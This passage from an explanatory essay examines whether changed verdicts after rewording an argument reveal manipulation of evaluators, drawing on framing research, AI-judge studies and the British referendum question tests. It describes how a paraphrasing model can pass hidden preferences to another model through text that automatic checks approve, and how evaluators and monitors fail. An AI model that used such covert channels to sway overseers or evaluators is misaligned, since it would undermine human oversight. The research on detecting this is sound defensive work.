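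Gisler and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it to name its favourite animal. It named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, much smaller for wolves and elephants, and could have been chance for owls. When the model with the dolphin instruction paraphrased insults about dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points.

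The preference may have been conveyed by wording choices that the fidelity check treated as harmless. The check may also have missed small differences in meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that no humans validated the paraphrases. Either way, several automatic checks approved text that still conveyed the preference.

This experiment falls well short of showing that a faithful paraphrase can sway a verdict. The learner was trained on 10,000 sentences, while an evaluator just reads one argument, and the writer and learner were the same model. The experiment does suggest that a rewriter can leave traces of its own preferences in text whose content seems intact. Sher and McKenzie's speakers also revealed something through their choice of words, but human listeners could pick it up.

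### Human raters

Subasic and colleagues also asked people whether their reworded instructions were equivalent. They had used Claude 3 Opus, an older AI model, to write four variants of each instruction they took from earlier research. Three annotators rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether pairs of instructions required the same task. The average rating was 76.

The annotators agreed well with one another, scoring 0.78 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The missing 24 points are therefore harder to dismiss as carelessness, because if the raters agreed about which pairs were less alike, they were probably right about some of them.

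The question in one instruction was whether a response was "understandable", and in its variant, whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". A reader can understand a difficult response with some effort, so the second question is stricter. An AI judge could therefore correctly answer yes to the first and no to the second.

People who used the instructions mostly ignored such differences in wording. Ten annotators rated 650 items under varying instructions, and their agreement was 0.80. The AI judges, most of which have since been replaced by newer models, had an agreement of 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same and an average of 0.40 when the wording varied. By task, the average across models ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The raters' approval therefore predicted people's responses fairly well but AI judges' responses poorly. It cannot show whether a judge that changed its rating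 made a mistake or took "easy to comprehend" more literally than people do.

A rewording that people have approved as neutral can still affect human evaluators too. Subasic and colleagues cite a study in which rewording the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although they had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

Raters also need to see the context. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded the answers in multiple-choice tests to find out whether AI models knew the facts or only recognised familiar wording. For English and Spanish, two annotators each checked 20 rewordings. They approved all of the Spanish ones and 19 of the English ones. The one they did not approve was for the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" It changed the answer "wind direction and amount of erosion" to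 "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows".

Both annotators objected to the rewording because the question asked for two terms. The original and reworded answers describe the same things, and a rater who hadn't seen the question would probably have approved the change. The original answer was presumably already wrong, since erosion isn't weather, but the rewording gives a test-taker a second reason to rule it out.

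Expert knowledge can help someone notice a difference between two wordings, but it can also make them miss one. In a question about identifying minerals, the rewriter changed the correct answer from "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" to "Streak test". A geologist would recognise the name of the procedure. A student who doesn't know the name isn't told what to do, but the word "test" may hint that this is how to identify a mineral. A small model in the study switched from a wrong answer to this one after the rewording. Janeiro and colleagues interpret such switches as evidence of knowledge that the original wording had hidden, but a lucky hint would produce the same switch.

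Finding no faulty rewordings in a sample of 20 is also weak evidence about a large collection. If 14% of the collection were faulty, a random sample of 20 would still contain no faulty rewordings about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Asking the evaluator

An independent rater may not know what the evaluator already knows, so they can't always tell whether a word like "misses" would give the evaluator new information. This is a reason to let the evaluator decide whether two versions are equivalent.

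Kahneman and Tversky eventually adopted this approach for framing effects, partly because researchers disagreed about whether the two versions of the disease problem were equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues quote Kahneman's explanation from 2000 that the decision maker should consider both versions and say whether the differences are "sufficiently consequential to justify different choices". Someone who says they are not, but who chose differently in the two versions, has been inconsistent by their own standard, so nobody else has to decide what the versions mean.

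For the screening argument, a tester would collect the doctor's two verdicts and then show the doctor both versions. The doctor might say that the versions make the same case and that the counts helped them notice an earlier mistake, or might point to a premise that appears in only one version.

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to want consistent answers. They described respondents who were puzzled by their own conflicting choices and wished to avoid them, but reported no figures. In 1993 Deborah Frisch gave participants both versions of the disease problem and asked those whose two answers differed whether they should have treated the versions alike. In her first experiment 69% said yes, but only 47% did in her second.

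In one experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants considered a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made it obvious that these were the same result. Just over half of the participants still thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Reading an argument for consistency, an argument for taking hints from the wording, or both made no significant difference.

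In a second experiment, participants rated how lean some minced beef was compared with other beef on the market. One version described the beef as "85% lean" and the other as "15% fat", and 45% of participants gave different ratings. When the researchers put the versions side by side and pointed out that only the framing differed, 15% changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Only 2% changed them after reading arguments for both views.

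A third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem, in which about 20% of participants made different choices under the two wordings. In both of these experiments, participants also rated how reasonable it was to respond differently. Higher numbers mean more reasonable:

| Experiment | Responded differently | Responded the same |
|---|---|---|
| Beef, before the arguments (midpoint 6) | 6.4 | 3.3 |
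| Beef, after the arguments (midpoint 6) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Disease problem, before the arguments (midpoint 0) | 1.3 | 0.1 |

On average, the people influenced by the wording thought its influence was reasonable. They may have had good reasons from the start, since a seller who mentions fat may know that the beef is fattier than most. Or they may have been defending what they had already done. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, which is a serious problem for a test of manipulation. If an author has misled an evaluator into thinking that a trivial difference matters, the evaluator will probably say that it matters.

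An evaluator can also dismiss an important difference, as DeepSeek did when it called the change from "often" to "always" minor. Kaliutau in effect asked his judges a version of Kahneman's question, and their answers depended heavily on whether they had a checklist. McKenzie and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and they cite a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck with rather different results. A tester who relies on an evaluator therefore has to word the question to the evaluator neutrally too.

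### Letting an opponent approve the wording

People who disagree have an incentive to notice unfair wording. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, proposed in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) that each side in a debate should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before replying. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later popularised a more demanding version, in which the restatement should be so clear and fair that the opponent wishes they had thought of it.

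The rule protects an argument from a rewriter who wants to weaken it. If the rewriter changed "most people who test positive are healthy" to "some people who test positive are healthy", an inattentive rater could miss the change, but the argument's author would object.

The author's approval offers little protection against a rewriter who makes the argument stronger. The author might be delighted with a version that supplies a better premise about the harm of waiting, but a changed verdict would then reflect the new premise. Dennett's version even encourages such improvements. This helps in a debate, where one should answer the best case for the other side, but a rewording test needs the argument that the evaluator originally read. A tester could also ask for approval from someone who rejects the conclusion, since that person has a reason to object if the rewording strengthens the argument.

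### How Britain tested two referendum questions

The Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees British elections, assesses referendum questions and has tried to find wording that both sides will accept. Under its guidelines, a neutral question shouldn't mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

For the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission hired the research company Ipsos to test this wording. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes interviews with 203 people and focus groups with 62 more in late 2012. Participants found the question clear and could answer it as they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" might lead people towards a yes. One voter felt free to answer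 no but said doing so "goes against the grain", according to Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (2013).

Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which participants widely saw as more neutral. The Scottish Government accepted the change, as the UK Parliament's *Committee welcomes Scottish Government's change of position on referendum question* (2013) records. The University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* welcomed the revision but noted that the new question still left open what independence would mean.

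Participants in the Ipsos research didn't expect the original wording to greatly affect the result. A 2021 experiment gives some support to that view. According to The Herald, researchers randomly gave almost 3,000 Scottish voters one of three questions. Support for independence was about 48% with the 2014 wording, just over 50% with "Do you agree", and below 45% with a choice between remaining and leaving. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between any two would be about 4 percentage points. The gap between the first two wordings could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "Do you agree" and the remain-or-leave question probably isn't.

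The referendum on European Union membership went through a similar process. The government's 2015 bill proposed the yes-or-no question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The research company GfK tested it in 5 focus groups and 89 mostly short interviews. People understood the question, but many objected that it mentioned only one of the options and made "yes" the answer for the status quo, according to WiredGov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015), a reprint of the Commission's press release.

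The Commission recommended asking whether the country should "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union", with those two options as the answers, and the government accepted. Participants in earlier research had considered this wording the most neutral of those tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013).

The Commission described the original question as "not significantly leading" and did not conclude that it would have changed many votes. It worried that campaigners and voters who saw the question as biased might not accept the result. That was a sensible concern for a body responsible for a referendum, but it does not show that the wording influences people.

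Pollsters tested the influence more directly. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports that swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" seemed to have only a limited effect. Rentoul's *Daily catch-up* describes a ComRes poll that compared a yes-or-no question with a choice between staying in and leaving. The lead for membership was 27 points with the yes-or-no question and 18 with the stay-or-leave question, and more people were undecided on the latter. The results are compatible because YouGov kept yes and no as the answers, while ComRes replaced them.

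If the 9-point difference in the ComRes poll was real, at least one of the formats influenced people's answers. The poll doesn't show which one. The testers of Leela Chess Zero had the same difficulty when the engine evaluated two equivalent boards differently. It is reasonable to choose the format that people consider fairer, but the polling figures alone don't show that it is neutral.

### Is agreement the same as neutrality?

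The Commission heard more from one side because that side put in more effort. Renwick and Hazell report in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions for the future* that the UK Independence Party, which wanted to leave the EU, lobbied for a change and many of its supporters wrote to the Commission. The Labour Party made no official submission. A side that doesn't object may be satisfied, or it may not have looked closely.

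Renwick and Hazell also doubted that the new question was balanced outside the polling station. "Leave" works well in a slogan, and two campaigns had already used it in their names. Their opponents chose the clumsier "Britain Stronger in Europe". A pro-European campaigner might have raised this problem, but a focus group asked to read a ballot paper would have had little reason to think of it. Renwick and Hazell suggested that the Commission consult experts on campaigning when one side fails to make its case.

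The Commission doesn't treat approval as permanent either. Holyrood's *Electoral Commission would want to review Yes/No question ahead of indyref2* (2019) reports that the Commission wanted to assess the question for any second independence referendum even if the wording was unchanged from 2014. Words can gain associations in a campaign, so a wording that once seemed fair to both sides may later favour one.

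A wording that both sides have examined closely and accepted may be balanced without being neutral. Suppose a proponent of the screening argument insists on "most people who test positive are healthy", an opponent wants "some", and they compromise on "many". Because 400 healthy people out of 1,000 could count as many, the new version no longer supports the claim that a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right.

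Opponents can also share a mistake. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists overestimated what a positive test means. Two doctors who make that mistake might disagree about whether treatment should wait and still both accept "the test is 90% accurate" as a fair summary. That summary omits the false positives, and the argument depends on them.

Wording can also be balanced because it pushes different people in opposite directions. A referendum question that offered "freedom" on one side and "security" on the other might move as many voters one way as the other, leaving the total vote unchanged. Both campaigns could accept the question even though it influenced individual voters. That influence matters for a rewording test, which usually concerns an individual evaluator's verdict.

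Balance is a more reasonable goal for a referendum than for an argument. The Commission has no correct result to protect and has to treat both answers alike. An evaluator may have to judge an argument that is much stronger than the objections to it, and a neutral rewording should preserve that difference. Opponents can find faults that others miss, but giving them a veto would let them weaken a sound argument until they found it acceptable.

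### Measuring how well a check works

A tester can test any of these authorities as Kaliutau tested AI judges, by planting changes whose importance is known. Human raters might receive a version of the screening argument with "nearly all" in place of "most". Opponents should receive some changes that help their side and some that hurt it, since they have less reason to report the helpful ones. The tester should also include harmless changes, such as "fourteen days" for "a fortnight", to see whether the authority rejects too many rewordings.

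How far to trust an approval depends on the share of rewordings that are faulty, as well as on these two error rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check approves 95% of sound rewordings and 20% of faulty ones. If 100 out of 1,000 rewordings are faulty, it approves 20 of those and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so about 2% of the approved rewordings are faulty. Kaliutau's reviewer found possible unplanned changes in 20 of 24 passages. At that rate, 200 out of 240 rewordings would be faulty. The check would approve 40 of those and 38 of the 40 sound ones, so about half of the approved rewordings would be faulty.

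The calculation works like the one for the disease test, with faulty rewordings in place of healthy people. Some of the 20 changes may have been too slight to affect a verdict, and a more careful rewriter would make fewer. When most of the rewordings are faulty, a tester may gain more from a better rewriter than from a slightly better check.

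## What a changed verdict does and does not show

Suppose a doctor accepts the screening argument but rejects a reworded version of it. A tester who concludes that the author manipulated the doctor relies on four premises: the two versions have the same content, a sound verdict depends only on content, the verdicts differ by more than chance, and nothing legitimate in the presentation could have changed the verdict. Any of these premises can be false, so the change has at least six possible explanations.

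| Explanation | What might have happened | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Altered content | The rewriter changed "treatment should wait" to "treatment must wait" | Same content |
| Changed comprehension | The new version is harder to follow, or clear enough to expose a gap | Nothing legitimate in the presentation |
| Lost or added speaker signal | "Misses 10%" became "detects 90%", which removed a hint that better tests exist | Nothing legitimate in the presentation |
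| No settled view | The doctor has no firm opinion on how much harm a delay does | Sound verdicts depend only on content |
| Chance | The doctor would have wavered on rereading the same text | More than chance |
| Manipulation | The original used a frightening word for the treatment | None |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a dishonest author may write "misses" because readers take it as a hint. In that case, the doctor has lost a signal and the author has also manipulated the doctor.

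### How often a flag is right

A changed verdict counts less against an author the more often rewording also changes the verdict on honest arguments. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are manipulative, and a tester flags every argument whose verdict changes after rewording. Rewording changes the verdict on 70% of the manipulative arguments. It also changes the verdict on 25% of the honest ones if it is clumsy, but on only 5% if it is careful.

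| | Clumsy rewording | Careful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative arguments flagged | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Honest arguments flagged | 20 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Flags that are right | 14 of 34 (41%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

With clumsy rewording, a flagged author is more likely to be honest than manipulative. Careful rewording reverses this only if manipulation is fairly common. If just 20 arguments in 1,000 were manipulative, a test with careful rewording would still flag 49 honest arguments and only 14 manipulative ones.

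Good rewriting can also contribute to the 25%. For example, turning percentages into counts may change many verdicts on honest arguments by making the arguments easier to follow. A tester can estimate this rate by rewording arguments from people with no reason to mislead anyone. The 70% is harder to estimate because the tester needs a collection of manipulative arguments that resemble the ones they have yet to find.

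### Verdicts on questions with no settled answer

McKenzie and colleagues reject an assumption behind the usual case against framing effects, which is that a rational person can rank any two options, either preferring one or finding them exactly equal. If someone found a hat and $15 exactly equal, adding a cent to the money would settle the choice. But a person who values the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 is just as undecided at $15.01. Such a person may take the hat under one description and the money under another without making a mistake either time.

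The screening argument's recommendation can leave a doctor in this position. Of every 98 people who test positive, about 9 are ill and 89 are healthy. Waiting for a second test delays treatment for the ill people and spares the healthy ones treatment if the second test clears them. On these figures, waiting is better if delaying one ill person's treatment does less than about ten times the harm of treating one healthy person (89 / 9 ≈ 9.9). A doctor who puts the ratio between 5 and 20 has no settled view on whether to wait, and the wording may change the verdict.

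McKenzie and colleagues trace unsettled rankings to two sources. The doctor's values may be imprecise, as in this example, or they may conflict. Their example of conflict is Sartre's student, who felt a duty to leave and fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother. They distinguish both cases from a third, in which a person's values and beliefs determine which option is best but the person can't work out which it is. A doctor who wavers over whether most people who test positive are healthy is in the third position. The claim is true, so one of the doctor's two verdicts is wrong.

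A tester can look for unsettled views by letting evaluators answer "undecided" or by strengthening the case slightly. If the disease affected one person in 110 instead of one in 100, the break-even ratio would rise from about 10 to about 11. That change should decide the matter for a doctor who was exactly balanced, but a doctor who puts the ratio between 5 and 20 would still be undecided.

None of this excuses the author. Readers without a firm view are the easiest to sway with a well-chosen word, so a manipulative author has the most to gain from them. Someone may have tried to influence a doctor improperly even if the doctor made no mistake.

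### Repeating the same wording

Chance is the easiest explanation to test with an AI evaluator. In the JudgeSense experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues had each judge answer under one instruction twice and under a reworded instruction twice. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a judge gives answer *k* under the first wording, and *q*ₖ the probability under the second. Then:

- Agreement with itself on a repeat, averaged over the two wordings, is ½(Σ*p*ₖ² + Σ*q*ₖ²).
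- Agreement across the two wordings is Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ.
- The second minus the first is −½Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

The difference is never positive, and it is zero only if the wording does not shift the probabilities. Because the formula squares the shift, moderate shifts look small. If a judge accepts an argument 60% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, agreement falls by only 4 percentage points.

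On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points on whether a statement was true, 4.5 on which of two responses was better, about 18 on coherence ratings and 3 on relevance ratings. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that mattered. Once they allowed for the likelihood that models from one company behave alike, only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more neighbouring ratings to move between. The loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low".

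A judge that is inconsistent on repeated items can seem less sensitive to rewording than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku on the coherence ratings directly and then inside an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty. In the harness, its agreement on repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The apparent loss from rewording, which is the gap between the two rates, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less consistent on both measures. The researchers draw no conclusions from a judge that agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats.

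Without repeated runs of the same wording, a tester can mistake noise for an effect of wording. Subasic and colleagues found agreement of 0.40 when they varied the wording, but agreement was 0.39 when they kept the wording fixed and raised the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) from near zero to 0.7. Noise also differs from question to question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, had a flip rate of 0% on some questions and 46% on others, so an average over many questions is a poor guide to any one of them.

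For a single argument, the tester needs many runs. If a judge accepts the original in 11 of 20 runs and the new version in 15 of 20, the gap could easily be due to chance. The same proportions in 100 runs each would be hard to explain by chance, but that would eliminate only one of the six explanations.

### Splitting a response into meaning and form

After ruling out chance, a tester might hope to divide what is left into a response to what the argument means and a response to how it is put. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes this division as an equation. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of AI models. One describes another model's internal state in English, and its partner tries to recover that state from the description. Denamganaï wanted to know how far the partner responds to wording rather than meaning. In simplified notation,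 for a text *c*:

response(*c*) = *g*(*m*(*c*)) + *e*(*c*), where |*e*(*c*)| ≤ ε

Here *m*(*c*) is the meaning, which all paraphrases of a text share, and *g* is the response to that meaning. The form term *e*(*c*) is the effect of everything else about the wording, and it never exceeds ε in either direction. The scores of two paraphrases can therefore differ by at most 2ε. If wording never moves an evaluator's score by more than half a point in either direction, a gap of more than one point between two arguments must come partly from their meaning.

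The right value for ε is hard to find because the bound has to hold for the worst rewording as well as the typical one. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from 60 conversations. The median rewording moved the recovered state only 2% as far as a description of a different state would have, but 5% of rewordings moved it more than 25% as far. An AI judge had approved these rewordings as keeping the meaning, and reading them did not reveal which ones would cause the large shifts.

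Denamganaï admits that the difficulty "lies entirely in the modelling choice" that a response splits into these two parts. Comprehension shows what can go wrong with that choice. Suppose a reader scores the sound screening argument and the flawed version, in which one person in five has the disease, each in percentages and in counts. These invented scores are out of 10:

| | Percentages | Counts |
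|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 4 | 8 |
| Flawed argument | 4 | 1 |

Counts raise one argument's score by 4 points and lower the other's by 3, because they let the reader tell the arguments apart. A fixed effect would have moved both scores by the same amount, so the effect of the form depends on the argument's meaning.

The equation can still hold if *e*(*c*) depends on the whole text, as Denamganaï's notation allows, but then it fits any set of scores if ε is large enough. Here ε would have to be at least 2, and the reader's improvement would count as a response to form, as if a rhyme or a frightening word had caused it. A reader can therefore have a large ε either from being easily swayed or from having just understood the argument.

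### Rewording a step that should not matter

A different control rewords part of the text that shouldn't affect the verdict. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used it on AI judges that read the step-by-step log of an agent's failed run and try to find the faulty step. They suspected that the judges might be recognising how faulty steps are phrased instead of checking them against the rest of the log. In 285 logs from a text game, they had another model reword the reasoning at the faulty step and, separately, at the step before it.

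If the judges depended on phrasing, only rewording the faulty step should have lowered their accuracy. Rewording that step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, and rewording the step before it lowered each by less than 2 points. All of these changes could be due to chance. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 of the rewordings themselves and considered 56 equivalent to the originals and 4 slightly different.

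This is weaker evidence of stable verdicts than it may seem. Accuracy stays the same if a judge corrects ten wrong answers and changes ten right ones to wrong. The rewording also left most of the suspicious phrasing in place, since a simple program that scored each step without seeing the others still picked out the faulty step in 273 of the 285 logs. Xu and Gao add that keeping the claims fixed can't show whether the judges relied on those claims.

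In a test of the screening argument, the control might be a sentence about when the clinic is open. If rewording that sentence changed as many verdicts as rewording the base rate did, the tester should suspect the rewriter's style or a general effect of changing the text. If only rewording the base-rate sentence changed verdicts, the cause would be specific to that sentence, but the rewording could have altered its content, made it easier to understand or removed a signal.

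The irrelevant change also has to be about as large as the relevant one. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used "placebo edits", including synonym swaps, to test programs that read concepts such as sentiment from a language model's internal state. In one data set the placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites, so the two were not fully comparable. Two AI models also checked whether the edits were harmless. One accepted 88% to 97% of the placebo edits as harmless, and the other accepted 44% to 72%.

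### Rewording there and back

Rewriters tend to make changes they weren't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, even when told to change only one feature. They were studying reward models, which score AI responses during training, and wanted to separate the effect of the chosen feature from that of such side changes. They therefore reworded each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compared the two rewordings with each other.

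They tried this on film reviews after adding typing errors to the ones that began with a vowel. The opening letter shouldn't affect a review's score. One review with added errors scored −7.6. When GPT-4o reworded it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewordings correctly suggests that an opening vowel has no effect, whereas a comparison of the original with the first rewording would suggest that it lowers the score by two points.

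Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewording, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption fails whenever a change is hard to reverse. For example, a rewriter who calms a speech about refugee shelters may drop the detail about children sleeping in the rain, and a rewriter who makes the speech emotional again can't know to restore it. The second assumption is close to Denamganaï's split, so comprehension can violate it too.

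Even when both assumptions hold, this control removes only the effects of the rewriter's habits. A tester who turned the screening argument into counts and back into percentages would remove the effect of any stray polishing, but the counts would still be easier to understand than the percentages. The result is also an average over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the feature changed the verdict on a particular one.

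### Using more than one rewriter

If a verdict changes under one rewriter but not another, the first rewriter may have altered the content. A tester could therefore flag an argument only when two rewriters both change the verdict. In the invented example with clumsy rewording, if the two rewriters' effects are independent, both would change the verdict on 5 of the 80 honest arguments (0.25² = 6.25%) and about 10 of the 20 manipulative ones (0.7² = 49%). Two thirds of the flags would then be right instead of 41%, but the tester would miss about four more manipulative arguments.

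Real rewriters are unlikely to be independent. If the verdicts on 20 honest arguments change because counts are easier to understand, any competent rewriter who uses counts will change the same 20 verdicts. AI rewriters may also share mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of nine leading AI judges, from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that together they gave about as much information as two independent votes. Rewriters built on the same models are unlikely to be much more independent.

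### Checking what the evaluator understood

Testers can use arguments already known to be sound or unsound to tell whether rewording has improved a judge's understanding or made the judge more willing to agree, but they have to check after rewording that each argument is still sound or unsound. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) describes an experiment in which another team rewrote texts in the style of tweets, poetry or the Bible to see whether AI classifiers would change their answers. A survey of human readers found that many of the rewrites had changed the correct answer, so the classifiers were right to change their answers in those cases.

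Comprehension questions test whether the doctor understood the argument itself. The tester should ask them after collecting the verdict, because asking them earlier may prompt the doctor to work through the figures. A right answer makes better understanding a more likely explanation for the changed verdict but doesn't rule out the others, since a doctor can follow the arithmetic and still react to a frightening word for the treatment.

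To discourage evaluators from drawing inferences from a speaker's choice of words, a tester can tell them that a coin toss decided the wording. McKenzie and colleagues point out that random assignment makes the wording in an experiment uninformative, but participants usually don't know the wording was random and may interpret it as they would anyone else's choice of words. If the difference in verdicts disappears when evaluators are told about the coin toss, they were probably drawing inferences from the wording. If it persists, as the framing effect often did when Ghasemi and colleagues limited the speaker's choice of wording, the result is harder to interpret.

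### Evaluators that ignore too much

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training an evaluator until rewording no longer changes its verdicts. *RoParQ* (2025) similarly trains models for question answering to respond alike to paraphrases of a question. Its main measure is based on how much a model's accuracy varies between paraphrases, so a model that was equally inaccurate on all of them would score well. An evaluator trained this way could learn to ignore differences that should change its verdict.

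Image recognition researchers met this problem first. Many had tried to stop programs from changing their answers when a picture changed in ways too small for people to notice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew attention to the opposite failure, in which a change alters what the picture shows but the program gives the same answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that fixing one failure can worsen the other.

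The experiments used images of handwritten digits. One program came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it would keep giving the correct answer as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than a set amount. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. People looking at the results usually saw the new digit, but the program agreed with them on only 12% of the images. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the digit. Programs trained to resist larger changes did worse on images of this kind.

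Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a perfect measure of similarity would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Carried over to arguments, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a measure always places two arguments that deserve the same verdict closer together than two that deserve different verdicts.
2. Keep one argument known to be sound and one known to be flawed.
3. Give any new argument the verdict of whichever of the two is closer.

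The new argument then always gets the right verdict, so anyone who had the measure wouldn't need an evaluator. This rules out an easy and perfect content check for every possible argument, but not reliable checks for a few kinds of change, such as writing "fourteen days" for "a fortnight", because nobody could use those checks to grade an unfamiliar argument.

Changes that an evaluator may safely ignore are also harder to find in text. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) noted that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. It therefore tested reading comprehension programs by adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage, and found that they were bad at telling such sentences from ones that answered the question.

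AI judges already show this weakness. Chen and colleagues tested seven, which missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. The study compared two ways of overstating a scientific claim. An author can widen its scope, for example from one river basin to all of them, or make it more forceful by removing a "may" or adding "substantially and consistently". The judges were about 12 percentage points better at responding to wider scope than to greater force, and the difference was in the same direction for all seven. Chen and colleagues also proved that an evaluator's stability under harmless edits puts no upper or lower limit on its sensitivity to important ones, so a tester has to measure both.

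Training on both kinds of edit is a reasonable response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained a reward model to score pairs of responses as ties when they differed only in irrelevant ways, and also trained it on pairs in which one response was better in a way that mattered. This worked better than training on the second kind of pair alone. But someone has to decide which pairs are ties. If a change from "often" to "always" passes a content check and the developer labels that pair a tie, the evaluator will learn that the difference doesn't matter.

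### Acting on a changed verdict

A sceptic can fairly object that a result with six possible explanations is too ambiguous to act on. The controls narrow down the explanations, but they require more runs, more raters or more arguments with known answers. None of them detects manipulation directly, so a tester can infer it only by ruling out the other explanations. Meanwhile, in the example with clumsy rewording, a quarter of the honest authors come under suspicion.

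The objection is convincing if a flag leads to a penalty, but much less so if it only leads someone to read the argument again. Even with clumsy rewording, rereading the 34 flagged arguments would turn up 14 manipulative ones, while rereading 34 at random would turn up about 7. With careful rewording, the 18 flagged arguments would again include 14, compared with about 4 in a random 18. The reader doesn't have to know in advance why a verdict changed, because an altered premise, a confused doctor and a misleading word are all worth finding.

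A second reading helps only if it adds something the first one lacked. The reader might compare the two versions, ask the evaluator for reasons, or consult a specialist. If no one available can follow the argument, as may be the case with some arguments by advanced AI systems, rereading it may settle nothing. The changed verdict is still useful then, because it gives the overseer a reason not to rely on either verdict without further evidence.

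People may trust an unchanged verdict too much. In the example, the test misses 6 of the 20 manipulative arguments. It would miss any argument that misleads by leaving out unfavourable studies, because a faithful rewording would leave them out too.
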